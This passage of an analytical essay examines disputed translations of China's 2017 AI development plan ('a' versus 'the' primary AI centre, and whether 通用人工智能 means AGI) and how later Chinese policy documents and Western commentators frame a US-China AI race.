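In May 2026, Lis Siegel, a doctoral researcher at Oxford who studies how AI has changed US-China relations, discussed the translation on the podcast Computer Says Maybe. Siegel said Americans had taken one of the 2017 plan's main sentences to mean that China wanted to dominate AI or be the number one power in it. Because Chinese has no articles, Siegel thought "a more measured interpretation" was that China wants to be "a primary AI power or a primary AI center". The host, Alix Dunn, had introduced the point as a mistranslation, but Siegel "wouldn't say conclusively either way", explaining that translation was "not my forte".

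Siegel's version keeps DigiChina's adjective, "primary", and changes only the article. This is a smaller correction than "a major" and as defensible as the Associated Press's "a principal world center" was in 2017. But it doesn't explain the use of "dominate", which none of the 2017 translations used for the goal. Siegel also used "power" and "center" interchangeably, as some earlier summaries of the plan had.

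The wording took up about a minute of an episode that lasted more than forty. Siegel was more interested in why Americans read the plan as they did, and blamed a shortage in the United States of independent knowledge of AI and first-hand knowledge of China. Siegel called the plan a "dreamy shopping list" from a country that saw itself as the underdog. Siegel also drew on the political scientist Jinghan Zeng's account, in the book *Slogan Politics*, of Chinese leaders announcing a grand goal and ministries and regions then competing for the money attached to it. When the Chinese start-up DeepSeek became famous in early 2025, Siegel heard that some Chinese regulators were asking what the company was and where it had come from. If Siegel is right, the 2030 goal is a poor guide to what China will do, even if 主要 means "the main".

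### Earlier objections

Siegel credited "perspicacious researchers" with noticing the problem at once but did not name them, and it is hard to tell who they were. In August 2017, Wei Dai criticized the DigiChina translation on the online forum LessWrong, but over a different word, and did not mention 主要. Commenting under a link to the essays by Creemers and colleagues, Dai wrote that Chinese uses one word for both "safety" and "security". The translators had always chosen "security" in the passage on supervising AI, so Dai retranslated it.

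The milder reading is as old as the plan, though. On 21 July 2017, the Chinese financial news outlet Caixin Global published *China Outlines Ambitions to Become World Leader in AI by 2025*, which used the phrase "a major center for AI innovation, technology and applications". Xinhua used "a major center" a day later, which makes it less likely that Xinhua chose the phrase to calm foreigners. Caixin's editors evidently saw no conflict between "a major center" and "World Leader". Their headline also gave the date as 2025 instead of 2030.

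Caixin did not argue for its wording. In April 2026, an article on Meta-Guide, a self-published website, explicitly claimed that "major" is right and "primary" is wrong. It called the 2030 target notable for its "relative restraint" on the grounds that the operative word is "major". This is weak support, because the article gives no reason for preferring that translation and treats an ambiguous word as if it had one meaning. Siegel declined to choose between the two translations, which fits the Chinese better.

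### The criticism of the race story

Siegel's remarks were part of a wider argument about whether China and the United States are in an AI race. Yi-Ling Liu's article in Transformer draws on a paper, then forthcoming, that Liu wrote with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Shakeel Hashim and Coleman Snell. They argue that American technology companies promoted the race story for their own ends, though Liu acknowledges that some who tell it are "true believers with legitimate concerns".

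Liu describes the 2017 plan's goal as becoming "a world leader in AI by 2030" and does not object to the translation. Liu argues instead from what China has done since. Liu found no concerted move by the government to centralize computing power, which a serious state program to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually defined as AI that can do any intellectual task a human can, would require. Some Chinese companies say they want to build AGI, but with far less money. Zhipu AI had raised about $2 billion from funding rounds and its stock market listing, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI.

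This evidence counts against the claim that China is sprinting to AGI, but not against the claim that it wants to lead in AI more generally, which Liu's own summary of the plan accepts. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) quotes Ó hÉigeartaigh as saying that the story of China racing to superintelligence and lasting geopolitical dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". His conclusion is similarly specific, and is compatible with translating 主要 as "the main".

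The word "dominance" is also easier to find in Washington's official documents than in Beijing's. The first line of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 says the United States is "in a race to achieve global dominance in AI". Samm Sacks of New America, who was at a conference in Shanghai when the plan came out, told Liu that a Chinese participant said the line made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety rules. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* raises the related worry that China, even if it is not racing now, may feel forced to race if the story of a race becomes widely accepted.

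### How the press reports the goal

None of this has had much effect on news coverage. An Agence France-Presse report of July 2025, carried by Space Daily, used "leading" for the 2030 goal and described China as staking "its claim to global artificial intelligence leadership". In October, DW (2025), the German international broadcaster, wrote of a "leading AI power". "Leading" resembles the plan's "world-leading level", but DW again replaces "center" with "power". Its article ends with the law professor Robin Feldman comparing the AI race to a new Cold War that the country with the greatest lead will win, so few readers would take "leading" to mean one of several.

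*Beijing Just Dropped a Five-Year Plan, and AI Got Top Billing* (2026) lists among its references a March 2026 report in the journal Nature on China's new Five-Year Plan, headlined "China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI". English headlines often leave out articles, so this one could mean "a world leader" or "the world leader", the same ambiguity as in the Chinese wording.

### A second disputed term: 通用人工智能

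The 2017 plan contains another phrase that English readers have translated in two ways, and here the difference may matter more. The State Council's list of basic research topics includes 数据驱动的通用人工智能数学模型与理论. The first part means "data-driven" and the last part means "mathematical models and theories". Between them is 通用人工智能 (tōngyòng réngōng zhìnéng), which is now the usual Chinese term for AGI. But 通用 also means "general-purpose", and general-purpose AI may only be a system that can handle several kinds of task. The grammar also allows a third reading, in which 通用 describes the mathematical models and not the AI.

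Carson Elmgren, who prefers the translation "general-purpose artificial intelligence", argued against "AGI" in an article whose title denies that the plan included a goal of building it. Siegel, who summarized the article on the podcast, added that if the State Council had meant AGI in the Western sense, it would hardly have buried the term among research topics in a plan that the whole government was supposed to act on.

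Georgetown's CSET reads the plan very differently. One of its studies opens with the statement that the 2017 plan "announced" China's intent to create AGI. In an interview with Mercy Kuo for The Diplomat, William Hannas and Huey-Meei Chang of CSET dismissed the translation question. They said their team had studied thousands of Chinese documents on AI and found 通用人工智能 used interchangeably with "AGI," which often followed the Chinese term in parentheses. They added that Pei Wang, a colleague of the AGI researcher Ben Goertzel, had proposed the Chinese term for the same concept that Goertzel popularized as "AGI" in the early 2000s.

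*AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy*, published in October 2025 by the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research institute, takes the same side. It argues that the Party's idea of "frontier" technology has always included AGI, and cites the 2017 phrase as proof.

Hannas and Chang are probably right about how Chinese researchers use the term today, and their history of it shows that a writer in 2017 could have meant AGI. But usage across thousands of documents can't establish what the term meant in one line about mathematical models. "Announced" is also too strong for an item in a research list, whichever translation is right. The rest of CSET's study has better evidence, which doesn't depend on the wording of the 2017 plan. It examined Chinese scientific papers from 2018 to 2022 and found that most were about routine applications, but a significant number dealt with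 technologies that could lead to AGI.

In a High Capacity newsletter essay that Personal Learnings reposted, Kyle Chan accepted the translation "AGI" but rejected CSET's conclusion. He translated the phrase as "data-driven AGI mathematical models and theories", noted that it appears only once, in passing, and argued that Beijing does not seem focused on AGI. In testimony to Congress in April 2026, he described China as running "several different AI races", including one to make models more efficient.

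The choice of words matters to some readers. In March 2026, a LessWrong post titled *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan* called the news concerning. A commenter cited Elmgren's article and noted that the term had appeared in 2017, and the poster replied, "Certainly changes things." The commenter later described the phrase as "genuinely ambiguous" and expected misunderstandings in both directions.

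### The "AI Plus" opinions of August 2025

Later Chinese documents can show whether the government has stated its aim more clearly since 2017, though not what the drafters meant then. The first major one is the State Council's opinions on "AI Plus" (人工智能+), a program to bring AI into industry, public services and daily life. The opinions include a target for 2030, the same year as the disputed goal, of a 90 percent adoption rate for AI devices and agents, up from a target of 70 percent for 2027. But this target measures AI use within China.

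ChinaTalk's *China's New AI Plan* explains that the document ties AI to a national goal for 2035, 基本实现社会主义现代化 (basically achieving socialist modernization). In ChinaTalk's account, the closest the document comes to setting a goal for China's position in the world is a call for open-source projects and developer tools with "international influence". That resembles the 2017 plan's goal of "important influence" in AI research by 2030, and many countries can have influence at once.

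ChinaTalk concludes that the document measures China "against itself" and that its main purpose is to change China's economy and society, not the balance of power with Washington. The document mentions national security once, compared with 24 times in the American plan, and never mentions the military. *The AI Plus initiative*, by the research firm Trivium China, also treats the program as a domestic matter. It connects the program with Beijing's wish to "achieve more with less" through higher productivity, because the country will have fewer resources in the coming decades.

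ChinaTalk sensibly cautions that the Chinese military almost certainly has plans for AI, and that the foreign ministry is almost certainly following the competition with the United States. One would not expect an official text about adoption to discuss either. The opinions also did not replace the 2017 goal, which still has four years to run.

The Jamestown Foundation sees both a domestic program and a bid for power. It argues that Beijing is combining the spread of AI with the pursuit of AGI in a single "state-directed project of geoeconomic power". The two aims are compatible, because a country that uses AI everywhere would be stronger abroad. But according to Liu, the opinions do not mention AGI or superintelligence, so the foundation needs other documents and the behavior of companies to support its claim about AGI.

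### The 15th Five-Year Plan

The 15th Five-Year Plan, which the government released in March 2026 and which runs to 2030, has a sentence ending with 探索通用人工智能发展路径, "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". This is more likely to mean AGI than the 2017 phrase was, because nine years have passed and Chinese companies now talk openly about AGI. Paul Triolo, one of DigiChina's original translators, read it that way in DigiChina's *Forum* (2026), a collection of expert comments on the plan. But 探索 ("explore") is a cautious verb, and the LessWrong post counted less than half a sentence on AGI in the 140-page plan. Johanna Costigan, who co-edited the forum, called the official signals on AGI "tellingly sparse" but thought it equally telling that there were any. The LessWrong poster later argued that even a short mention can direct money, because Five-Year Plans usually influence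 which provincial leaders win promotion.

The new plan's language about China's place in the world is more combative than that of the AI Plus opinions. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics pointed to its aim of winning the "strategic initiative" in "fierce international competition", and to military metaphors such as storming "heavily fortified positions". The State Council had already used the phrase "strategic initiative" (战略主动) in 2017. Chorzempa saw "striking similarities" with the American plan, since both governments treat AI as crucial to strategic competition. The new plan mentions AI 52 times, compared with six times in the 2021 Five-Year Plan.

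Triolo also found the plan "sharper" and "more security-driven" than the last one, but attributed this partly to Washington's restrictions on China's access to advanced chips from 2022 on. Much of the new plan concerns removing bottlenecks and controlling critical technologies. Holding the initiative in a competition can mean being ahead or no longer being at risk of a rival cutting off one's supplies. The chip restrictions make the second, defensive meaning plausible but don't rule out the first.

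The plan also lists five fields in which China is to become a 强国, literally a "strong country": manufacturing, quality, aerospace, transportation and cyberspace. Mei Danowski of the consultancy Natto Thoughts translated the term as "superpower" in the same forum, although "power" is closer. AI is not among the five fields, possibly because the government now expects it to serve all of them.

More recently, Beijing has been open about wanting a leading role in global AI governance. Xi gave the keynote address at the 2026 World AI Conference in Shanghai, where a World AI Cooperation Organization based in the city was also established. DigiChina's *Forum* on the speech described the conference as a crucial place for Beijing to "pitch an alternate model for global AI development". Having the organization's headquarters in Shanghai would make China a center of AI governance, whether the 2030 goal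 is translated as "the" or "a" center of innovation.
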